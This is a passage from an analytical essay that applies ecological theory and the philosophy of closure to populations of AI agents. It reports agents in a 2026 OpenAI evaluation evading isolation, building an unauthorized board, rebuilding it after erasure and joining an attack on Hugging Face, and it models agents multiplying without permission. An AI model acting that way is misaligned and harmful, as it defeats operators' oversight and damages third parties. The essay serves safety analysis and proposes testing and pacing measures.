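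The posts, comments and communities on Moltbook are the main things that outlast its individual agents. Najarro and colleagues note that the record of posts and comments influences later behaviour and that some agents correct others who break local norms. These corrections might help maintain a norm, but we could count them as the population maintaining itself only if we knew that operators had not configured the agents to make them, and that the norm helped maintain something else that supported it. Moltbook shows that records of agent activity can last, and perhaps that some norms do, but it provides weak evidence of coordination and no evidence of closure.

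### A message board that agents built

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to evaluate their cybersecurity skills. It meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators found during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

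The board began on the evening of July 8, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly to share information or ideas or to ask for help.

The agents soon took on different roles. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it notes and handed over its research. This successor then gave other agents hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of their work on, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the successor. The successor also made some long-running agents recruiters. They persuaded agents with little budget left to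 run experiments for the group, even though the experiments could ruin those agents' own tasks.

The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold or stop, or veto a plan. The agents later set up personal mailboxes, and developed a way to sign messages after some began to impersonate others. Their efforts still sometimes broke down into conflict.

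This is much stronger evidence of coordination than anything from Moltbook. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a very long time. They relied on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and warn that this analysis may exaggerate how well the group coordinated. But the messages leave little doubt that agents divided work and acted on one another's requests.

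The board also had a culture that persisted, though only for a few days. Notes, tools and conventions remained available after the agents that made them had stopped, and agents from new batches, which OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11, found the board and joined in. The founder also handed over to a successor, which shows that the work could continue under a different agent.

This population comes closer than the others to repairing its own shared files. Message signing is especially suggestive because impersonation made the board less reliable and agents responded by changing how it worked. Conventions could also have helped agents find the shared tools and notes, which in turn helped new agents keep to the conventions.

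But nobody has tested either half of that circle. New agents often worked out almost immediately how to post, so they may not have needed the notes to learn the conventions. The circle would also have to last long enough for agents to repair each part, but most of the activity happened within about four days.

### What happened when parts of the board disappeared

Two interruptions give some idea of what the agents could restore. Before the July evaluation, agents had used an earlier board that, like the later one, relied on OpenAI's internal store of software packages. Heavy use by agents took the store down on July 4. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the old messages.

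Agents started communicating again on July 8, after OpenAI restarted its experiments. They set up at least two boards, and the founder of the main one didn't know about the other. The boards apparently reappeared because agents in similar circumstances found similar solutions, not because anything left of the old board helped to rebuild it. The outage also shows that agents can damage an external condition they depend on.

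The other interruption removed agents instead of messages. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect something outside the population ended the runs. Activity fell sharply, although the messages were still there. The agents' failure to find what they wanted also contributed to the decline, so we can't tell exactly how much the group depended on its coordinators.

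The roles on the board had survived one change of personnel, when the founder handed over its work, but both agents were running at the time. After many agents stopped at once, notes and tools could help only agents that OpenAI had already launched or would launch later. OpenAI also supplied the models, budgets, storage and tasks. The board therefore could not maintain its own membership as the plants and animals of a forest do. This dependence would not rule out closure among the shared files, since the invented shipping agents relied on their operator for much the same things.

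### Agents with files and money of their own

Some other projects that Najarro and colleagues survey give agents more control over what shapes them. In *Agents of Chaos*, six agents ran on separate virtual machines and communicated through chat and email. Each had files that described its identity, memories and routines. The agents could change these files, which the system repeatedly fed back into the language model.

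Such a file helps to shape the agent that later edits it. If the edits also keep the file useful, it helps to maintain itself, but a single file is not a closed set. One agent might have a closed set of files if its routine included instructions for correcting its memory and its memory recorded which parts of the routine had failed. That set would belong to the agent rather than the population. The population would be closed only if files belonging to several agents helped to maintain one another.

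The six agents exchanged practical knowledge and coordinated their actions, but they also spread unsafe instructions and confusion about who was who. So the channel that could let agents repair one another's files can also let them damage those files. The survey describes the spread of these changes but not whether the upkeep of one agent's files depended on another's.

Spore.fun reduces the operator's role further. Its agents take part in social media and in markets that run on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. They can produce descendants that inherit parts of their configuration with changes, and secure computing environments let them operate with limited direct human intervention. Najarro and colleagues also discuss Sovereign Agents, a related proposal to give agents a lasting identity and memory that don't depend on a single company.

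Projects like these could bring more of what agents need inside a closed set. If agents paid for the computers that stored and ran them with money they earned, an analyst might trace a path from the agents' configuration to the upkeep of their hardware. But the path would go through markets and the work of many people, so it would have the same problem as the customers' payments in the shipping example.

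Running without an operator is not evidence of closure either, because an agent could run for months on an unsupervised machine without repairing anything.

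## Can a population of AI agents persist or grow without being closed?

A population that produces too few new members to replace those it loses can still keep up its numbers for years if others keep arriving. Ecologists call such a population a sink, and the population that supplies it a source. *Sources, Sinks, and Population Regulation* (1988), an early statement of the idea, describes how surplus young from productive habitats can maintain populations where deaths exceed births.

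People can easily mistake a sink, which would shrink without immigration, for a population that sustains itself. At Wexford in Ireland, Greenland white-fronted geese seemed numerous enough to supply other sites. *Integrated population modelling reveals a perceived source to be a cryptic sink* estimates that the population there multiplied by 0.99 a year with migration, which is almost steady, but by only 0.90 with migration blocked in the model. At the lower rate, 1,000 geese would fall to about 350 in ten years.

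Arrivals can make up for deliberate removal. Every year from 2001 to 2008, researchers in the Rocky Mountains of Alberta removed all the adult butterflies they saw in two neighbouring meadows. This cut the number of young produced there by more than 75%, but neither population died out. *Immigration allows population persistence and maintains genetic diversity* attributes their survival to butterflies from other meadows.

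A population can also change from sink to source. *An invasive prey alters local and landscape contributions of sources and sinks* covers six populations of the snail kite, a bird of prey. All six were sinks before an invasive snail gave the birds a new food. Afterwards they were stable or sources about half the time, more often in the early years of the invasion than later.

### Do sink populations have functions?

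Adult insects from lakes and streams move onto nearby land, where birds, amphibians and other insects eat them. Dussault and Bouchard use this example to argue that a sink population can contribute as much to an ecosystem as one that sustains itself. On their persistence account, the insects have a function on land if they help the land ecosystem last. On the organizational theory, they seem to have no function there, because the land ecosystem doesn't maintain the supply of insects, so feeding birds doesn't explain their presence.

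El-Hani and Nunes-Neto reply that the closed system may be larger than the land ecosystem. If the source and the sink both belong to a larger closed system, each can have a function within it.

A system with a wider boundary is closed only if the sink also helps to maintain something that the source depends on. If the insects feed the birds and nothing returns to the lake, the system is still not closed. It would be closed if, for example, the birds spread the seeds of trees whose fallen leaves fed the lake.

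A population's persistence in linked habitats also does not show that those habitats are closed. *Global stability of an age-structured population model on several temporally variable patches* shows mathematically that, given suitable movement between habitats, a species can persist even if every habitat it uses is a sink, meaning one that could not support the population alone. Migratory birds may be an example, since they may have too little food to breed well in one habitat and may die in large numbers over winter in the other. This example concerns the number of birds, not whether the habitats maintain each other.

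An enabling constraint only has to help, so we may be able to attribute functions to some sinks without appealing to a larger system. A habitat that keeps most of a population alive from year to year helps it, even if the population also needs immigrants. If the population also helps maintain the habitat, both could belong to a closed set.

### Agents that operators keep restarting

Many populations of AI agents resemble sinks. Agents stop when they finish a job or use up their budget, and operators launch more. The number running may stay level for months, but that is weak evidence of how many the agents could sustain on their own.

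Ecologists separate a population's internal growth from the effect of migration by projecting the population with and without migration. *Environmental drivers of metapopulation dynamics throughout the full annual cycle* does this for groups of geese, comparing their growth with arrivals only, departures only, both, and neither. An analyst could similarly separate the agents that an operator launches from those that other agents launch.

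Suppose 1,000 agents are running and 100 stop each day. The operator launches 60 replacements, and the running agents, with the operator's permission, launch another 40, so the total stays at 1,000. If the operator stopped launching agents, and the daily rates of stopping and of launches by running agents stayed at 10% and 4% of the population, the population would shrink by 6% a day, leaving about 156 agents after 30 days.

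The other rates might not stay the same. Ecologists call a habitat a "pseudosink" when immigration has pushed its population above what it can support. Deaths exceed births there, but if immigration stopped, the population would shrink and then hold steady. Similarly, agents might stop sooner because too many were competing for the same work. To tell a pseudosink from a true sink, the analyst would have to pause the operator's launches and see whether the population levelled off or died out.

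A population can be a sink and still have closure among its shared files, even if its agents rely on their operator for every launch, as those on the July 2026 message board did.

### A model of growing populations

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) adapt a standard growth model from ecology to study when a population of agents could grow through its own activity. They are worried about agents that add to their numbers without permission. They define a unit of the population as an active AI system that can help add more units. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. Restarting a system counts as an addition only if it results in an extra active system.

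In the main version of the model, all the units collaborate on one attempt to add more. The population N changes as follows:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

Here τ is the average length of an attempt, p(N) is the probability that it succeeds, κ is the average number of units that a success adds for each existing unit, and μ is the fraction of existing units lost in time τ. Expected additions equal expected losses when p(N) = μ/κ. The population grows when p(N) is above this threshold and declines when it is below.

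For illustration, let κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, so that the threshold is 0.2. At two other success probabilities, the growth per interval is:

0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.05 when p = 0.1

0.5 × 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.05 when p = 0.3

The population shrinks by about 5% per interval in the first case and grows by about 5% in the second. After ten intervals, 1,000 units would become about 610 or about 1,650.

If the units work independently, each has the same chance of success however many others there are. Doubling the population then doubles both the additions and the losses, so whether it grows depends only on the ability of the individual units, not on the population's size.

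Collaboration changes this because a larger group may succeed more often. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through branching options, in which units explore different branches and share what they find. This leads them to the formula:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

The success probability is p₀ at some tested population size N₀, and β measures the gain from collaboration. Each doubling of the population multiplies the probability of failure by 2^(−β). In their worked example, 16 units succeed with probability 0.1, β is 0.035 and the threshold is 0.2. Combining this with κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1 gives:

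| Units | Probability of success | Growth per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.10 | −5.0% |
| 100 | 0.16 | −2.2% |
| 463 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 0.24 | +2.0% |
| 21,000 | 0.30 | +5.0% |

The critical size is about 463 units, so a laboratory that tested only 16 would see the population decline, although 2,000 units of the same kind would grow.

Ecologists say a population has a strong Allee effect if it declines whenever it is below a critical size. In a weak Allee effect, members do better when there are more of them, but even a small population can grow. The effect is named after Warder Allee, who reported with E. S. Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

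### How far to trust the threshold

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a "toy theory" and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. They assume that the mix of agents stays the same as the population grows, that nothing the agents need becomes scarce, and that the fraction lost per interval doesn't depend on the population's size. The last assumption could fail if large populations were easier to detect and shut down. Because the model leaves out scarcity, a population above the critical size grows forever in it, which no real population could do.

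In the model, whether a population grows also depends on how much useful work a larger group does. If a shared channel or evaluator limits the group, its success probability levels off, and if collaboration adds too little, the population cannot grow at any size. If crowding makes very large groups less effective, the population grows only between two critical sizes, which are about 760 and 2,610 units in one example. Since it shrinks above the upper limit, it should settle near 2,610, so the model allows for a population that persists without growing indefinitely.

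The critical size is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a benchmark of software-security problems, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the rest of the worked example unchanged, these values give critical sizes from about 1,780 down to about 90. The benchmark doesn't test whether agents can increase their own numbers, and many other curves would fit three points, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the data don't contradict the model.

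The equation also describes averages, which may be misleading when the outcome depends on one joint attempt. With κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, a population of 400 is below the critical size of 463, so its expected growth is slightly negative. But a single success would add 200 units while 40 were lost, leaving 560. A population that is expected to shrink could therefore grow past the critical size by luck.

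### Growth without closure, and closure without growth

The model counts units but doesn't describe what each one maintains. It averages over the different kinds of unit, so it can't distinguish a population whose members have different roles from one whose members all do the same thing. It also represents collaboration by a single number, β, without modeling the messages and shared memory that collaboration requires. If the agents' notes went out of date, β would presumably fall, but the equation has no term for damage to the notes or their repair.

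A population could therefore grow while somebody else did all the upkeep. An operator's nightly backup, like the one that removed closure from the shipping example, could keep the notes accurate however many agents there were. The launches alone wouldn't create closure either, because a new agent need not help maintain the one that launched it. Even if an analyst treated the whole population as one constraint that helps to renew itself, it would be like a flame, which also helps to renew itself but isn't closed.

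Closure doesn't imply growth either. An adult animal is closed and may stay the same size for years. The shipping company could cut its agents from 300 to 50, and the four shared files would still form a closed system if the remaining agents kept using each file to help maintain the others.

Growth and closure may still affect each other. If agents collaborate through files they maintain themselves, failing to maintain those files could lower their success probability and make a growing population shrink. Growth could also damage the files, since more agents editing them would overwrite more of each other's work.

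### Testing larger populations

Crawley and Tanaka conclude that developers can't infer the safety of a large population from tests on a small one. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

One proposal is "ecological red teaming", in which developers test populations of different sizes in controlled settings to find out whether they could grow. Developers would measure how the probability of success changes with population size, how many units a success could add, and how quickly unauthorized agents are shut down. A second proposal is "population pacing", in which developers enlarge their deployments gradually, keep them below the estimated critical size, and estimate that size again for every new generation of models, since a population of more capable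 agents would need fewer members to grow.

Both proposals are sensible even if the formula for p(N) is wrong, because the tests would measure the curve directly. Pacing is harder if the estimate is as uncertain as the range from 90 to 1,780 suggests. Faster shutdown might provide a larger margin of safety. In the worked example, raising the share of units lost per interval from 10% to 15% raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 and the critical size from about 463 to about 21,000.

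These tests track how many agents there are and how often they succeed, so they wouldn't show whether a population was closed. Developers could test for closure by damaging shared files in the same controlled settings and comparing the repairs at each population size.

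## Can a closed population malfunction, and does it have a good of its own?

If developers damaged a population's shared files and the agents failed to repair them, an observer might say that the population was malfunctioning, that it was unhealthy, or that the developers had harmed it. These claims need different evidence. A part can fail while the whole stays healthy, as when a person loses her sight but is otherwise well. A system can also be healthy without mattering morally, as most people would say of mould on a wall.

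### Failing parts and healthy wholes

*Organizational Malfunctions and the Notions of Health and Disease* defines malfunction by an organism's own current organization and its ways of adapting, without comparing the organism with others of its kind. By this standard, a part can be unusual without being faulty. In Gilbert's syndrome, for example, the liver processes the pigment bilirubin poorly, but about a third of people with the syndrome notice almost no effects. A blind person's eyes malfunction, but she can adapt, partly through sharper hearing, and be healthy as a whole.

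Even people who accept the organizational theory dispute this definition. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, calls the leading version a "dual-order approach" and proposes an alternative. El-Hani and Nunes-Neto also think functioning and functioning well involve separate norms. A heart that pumps weakly is still performing its function, so we need a further standard to say that it pumps badly.

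### Introduced species

Ecologists have spoken of healthy and sick ecosystems since the 1970s. Critics such as Glenn Suter objected that only organisms can be healthy, so "ecosystem health" is a metaphor. In 2023, defenders of the organizational theory replied that ecosystems and organisms can both be closed, and that this is enough to give the term a literal meaning. They adapted two criteria from medicine. A closed system is healthy if either of these is true:

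1. None of its parts malfunctions in a way that threatens the system's maintenance of itself.
2. Some parts do malfunction, but the system adapts and compensates for them.

The main examples are species that people have introduced. In New Zealand, the buff-tailed bumblebee pollinates kiwifruit and at least 53 native plant species, and feeds on their nectar and pollen. It depends on the plants and helps to maintain them, so it has joined the closure. Devil's claw, a Mexican plant that grows wild in Australia, seems to contribute little to the ecosystem, but it doesn't reduce biodiversity or alter nutrient cycling. An introduced species can therefore stay outside the closure and leave the ecosystem healthy.

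The same bumblebee seems to be harmful elsewhere, including Israel and parts of South America. It competes with local bees for food and nest sites and spreads parasites, and several studies found that local plants produced fewer seeds. The health of an ecosystem therefore depends on whether pollination continues, not on where the bee came from.

Redonda, a small volcanic island in the Caribbean, is the clearest case of poor health. Goats and black rats arrived in the late 1500s. They destroyed nearly all the trees and most of the ground plants, and almost wiped out at least four species of lizard found nowhere else. With so few plants left, pollination suffered. The goats and rats depended on the island's plants and animals but did too little to maintain them. A restoration programme began in 2017, and the plants and invertebrates quickly started to recover.

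Strictly speaking, the goats did not malfunction, because a part must have a function before it can fail to perform it, and the goats never had one on Redonda. The parts that failed were the plants and pollinators, which could no longer support each other. An outsider that damages a closed system differs from a member that has stopped performing its function, although the effect on the system may be the same.

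Redonda also raises a doubt about the criteria. Goats and rats lived there for about four centuries, so the island may have become a poorer ecosystem that could maintain itself. The 2023 account rejects this possibility because too few species remained to perform the necessary functions. But it treats heavy biodiversity loss as a sign of poor health, even though a system with few species can still be closed. A better reason to reject the possibility would be that the remaining vegetation was still declining when the restoration began.

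### Compensation without a controller

The second criterion is harder to apply to ecosystems because it comes from a theory about organisms, which regulate themselves. One proposed example of ecosystem adaptation is that bumblebees short of pollen bite plants' leaves, which makes the plants flower sooner. Another is that plants under pressure from weeds may release chemicals that stunt the weeds' roots. Both responses help, but they are responses by individual bees and plants, so they don't show that the ecosystem regulates itself. El-Hani and Nunes-Neto say that ecosystems typically don't. The criterion could still work if ordinary stabilizing feedback counted as compensation.

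For Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, the deeper problem is that closure alone only distinguishes systems that maintain themselves from those that don't. An organism with regulation can respond to a threat in several ways and can choose the wrong one. A system that is merely closed can respond only by replacing its parts, so on the closure-only account we can identify a threat only after the system has failed.

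This seems too strict for forests. An ecologist could measure how much of its own upkeep a forest does and how quickly it recovers from a storm, and a steady drop in either would be a warning long before the closure broke down. Such measurements could support a graded notion of ecosystem health, but they wouldn't show that the breakdown would be bad *for the forest*, as opposed to the foxes that live in it or the people who walk there.

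### Objects of concern and bearers of duties

A thing has a good of its own if events can be good or bad for it, apart from anyone else's interests. Rust on a hammer is bad only for whoever wants to use the hammer. But biocentrists, who think that all living things deserve moral consideration, believe that a drought harms a tree itself, even though the tree can't feel anything.

El-Hani and Nunes-Neto think that closed ecosystems may also have a good of their own. They distinguish moral agents, which can make moral judgments and be responsible for what they do, from moral patients, which moral agents ought to take into account. A newborn is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. In their view, an ecosystem could also be a moral patient. People would then have a duty to help it persist without being owed anything in return.

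The same distinction applies to the parts. Someone who says that bees "should" pollinate a meadow means that the meadow needs pollination to keep going, not that bees do wrong if they don't pollinate it. El-Hani and Nunes-Neto add that nobody can derive a moral duty from facts about closure alone. We might learn from those facts what would help an ecosystem, but we need an ethical argument to show that we ought to help it.

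### Flames, hurricanes and memory files

The philosopher Sune Holm examines how far such arguments apply in *Teleology and Biocentrism* (2017). Biocentrists often say that an organism has a good of its own because it has purposes of its own. The organizational theory could support this claim, since it explains how a system can have the purpose of maintaining itself. It would also make the claim testable, because biologists could look for closure without agreeing on a definition of life.

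But if having a purpose of one's own is what matters, any system that has one may qualify, living or not. Holm calls this view teleocentrism instead of biocentrism. He thinks the organizational theory mostly restricts purposes to living systems, but he worries about two exceptions, flames and hurricanes, which also help maintain the conditions they depend on. Few biocentrists want to say that blowing out a candle harms it.

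The later definition of closure already excludes flames, and Bich argues that such structures have no purposes because they have only one constraint and so no division of labour. This answers the worry about candles, but not about other kinds of small closed sets. Two memory files that help to repair each other would pass the test that flames fail, and it is hard to believe that deleting both would wrong them.

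Bich proposes basing purposes on closure together with regulation. This would exclude the two files, unless some part of the pair regulated the rest. On current evidence it would also exclude ecosystems, at least from having purposes in the biological sense, though Bich leaves open whether some ecosystem could be regulated. A defender of ecosystems therefore has a difficult choice between closure alone, which admits the files along with the forest, and a regulation requirement that probably excludes both.

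Another critic doubts that closure supports purposes at all. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) argues that autocatalysis can meet the defining features of autopoiesis without having any purpose. This matters for ecosystems because the theory's defenders compare them to autocatalytic sets.

### Who benefits?

A system that has a purpose may still be unable to benefit from anything. Holm distinguishes what a part of an organism is supposed to do from what is in the organism's interest. For instance, a Pacific salmon's muscles are supposed to carry it upriver to spawn, even though the journey ends in its death.

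In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Moosavi takes the point further with an example from Mark Bedau. A stick floating down a river gets pinned against a rock and creates a backwash that holds it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays in place, but being pinned is not good for the stick. Moosavi argues that the organizational theory likewise explains why a system continues to exist, but that this doesn't show that continuing is good for the system unless we already assume that its existence is a good thing.

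A closed forest is much more complicated than a stick, and its parts maintain one another, but neither fact obviously shows that the forest can benefit from anything. Someone who thinks it can has to say what the benefit consists of, besides the forest's continued existence. A beneficiary is also harder to identify if the forest is only a weak individual with no clear boundary.

Moosavi also points out that having interests is at best necessary for mattering morally. The philosopher John Basl accepts that artifacts such as kitchen knives have interests but denies that those interests count for anything in moral decisions. Moosavi objects that Basl doesn't adequately explain why. Basl's position still shows that a closed system could have a good of its own in some thin sense without anyone having a duty to promote it.

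### A closed society that includes slavery

El-Hani and Nunes-Neto raise a hard case against their own view. Closure might extend to systems that include people, such as farms and cities. Suppose a society practises slavery and is organizationally closed. Enslaved people grow the food and build the roads, the food and roads sustain an army, and the army keeps the people enslaved. If closure is enough to give a system a good of its own, this society has one, and people seem to have some duty to keep it going.

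They reply that the people in such a society also have a good of their own, which slavery violates, so the society would be in conflict and would not have a good of its own. They suggest that a system's well-being should include the well-being of its parts, and that conflicts between the two generally involve some malfunction. They leave a fuller answer for later work.

The moral conclusion is right, but it doesn't follow from the theory, because the definition of closure includes no condition on how the parts fare. In the imagined society, forced labour helps to maintain the army that enforces it. By the organizational standard, the army is therefore performing its function, and a revolt that stopped the harvest would be a malfunction.

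Requiring all of a system's parts to do well would also mean that no forest has a good of its own, since forests always harm some of their members, as when wolves kill deer. El-Hani and Nunes-Neto could require only that each population does well, rather than each animal. But a slave society could meet this requirement by keeping up the number of enslaved people while treating every one of them terribly.

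It would be better not to infer a duty from closure. One can then say that the slave society maintains itself, perhaps very effectively, and that this gives nobody a reason to preserve it. Canguilhem's *Writings on medicine* (2012) supports separating closure from duty, since it holds that illness and remedy are related in radically different ways in organisms and societies. A doctor usually tries to get a patient's body working again, whereas the remedy for slavery is to stop the arrangement from working.

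### Agents that fail the population, or the people

The theory's defenders have not applied these distinctions to AI agents, so the rest of this section extends their work. In the invented shipping company, the agents' notes, scripts, tests and reputation table maintain one another. Suppose one long-running agent decides which script repairs to accept by using a memory file that the other agents keep up to date. The memory file then belongs to the closed set. If the agent starts to approve broken scripts, it malfunctions relative to the population. If a visiting agent with no role in the upkeep deletes half the notes, it is more like the goats on Redonda.

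We can't tell from either verdict whether the agent is doing what people want. The company might discover that the notes contain customers' private details and tell the agent to reject every script that restores the notes. The notes would then deteriorate, and so would the tests and scripts that rely on them. The agent would have stopped making its contribution by the population's standard, even though it was doing exactly what the company told it to do.

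Conversely, an agent that fails to perform its function in a group can benefit those outside it. If the July 2026 message board had been closed, signing messages might well have had a function in it. But many of the agents there were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face, so an agent that neglected to sign its messages would have failed the group and might have helped everyone else.

"Malfunction" and "health" are therefore risky words for reporting on agent populations, because readers tend to read blame or approval into them. A developer who calls a population healthy should say whether she means that it maintains itself or that it serves the people who rely on it. A population that undoes every change its operator tries to make could be very healthy in the first sense.

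### Whom to blame and what to repair

A closed set of files can't make moral judgments, so by El-Hani and Nunes-Neto's definition it can't be a moral agent. No one can blame or instruct the population as a whole unless it also has some way to form goals and make decisions as a group. A company that tells "the population" to stop leaking private details has to mean something more specific, such as a new instruction to each agent or a change to the files they all read.

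Instructions can go to the AI agents themselves, since they read them and often act on them. But responding to text isn't enough to make the agents responsible when things go wrong. Operators and designers are much clearer candidates for blame, because they decide what the agents may do, what the agents share and who watches them. The lack of a collective agent doesn't excuse these people, just as someone who releases goats on an island isn't excused because the goats are blameless. How much blame operators and designers deserve depends on what they could have foreseen and prevented.

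The part that needs repair may not be the party to blame. Suppose an entry in the shipping agents' notes wrongly lists the tests for one port as optional. If an operator replaced every agent, the new ones would read the same entry and make the same mistake. The entry has to change, even though a file can't be to blame.

Closure can make even this difficult. If the operator deletes only the bad entry, a repair script may treat the gap as damage and rebuild the entry from old messages. To make the correction last, the operator would also have to correct the messages or change the script. The dependences that protect a population from accidents can also preserve its errors, so it helps to know which files maintain which others before intervening.

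Sometimes changing the shared files isn't enough either. The agents at OpenAI built new message boards soon after the company erased the old one. The operator probably needed to change something it controlled, such as the tasks it set or the access that let the agents build a board.
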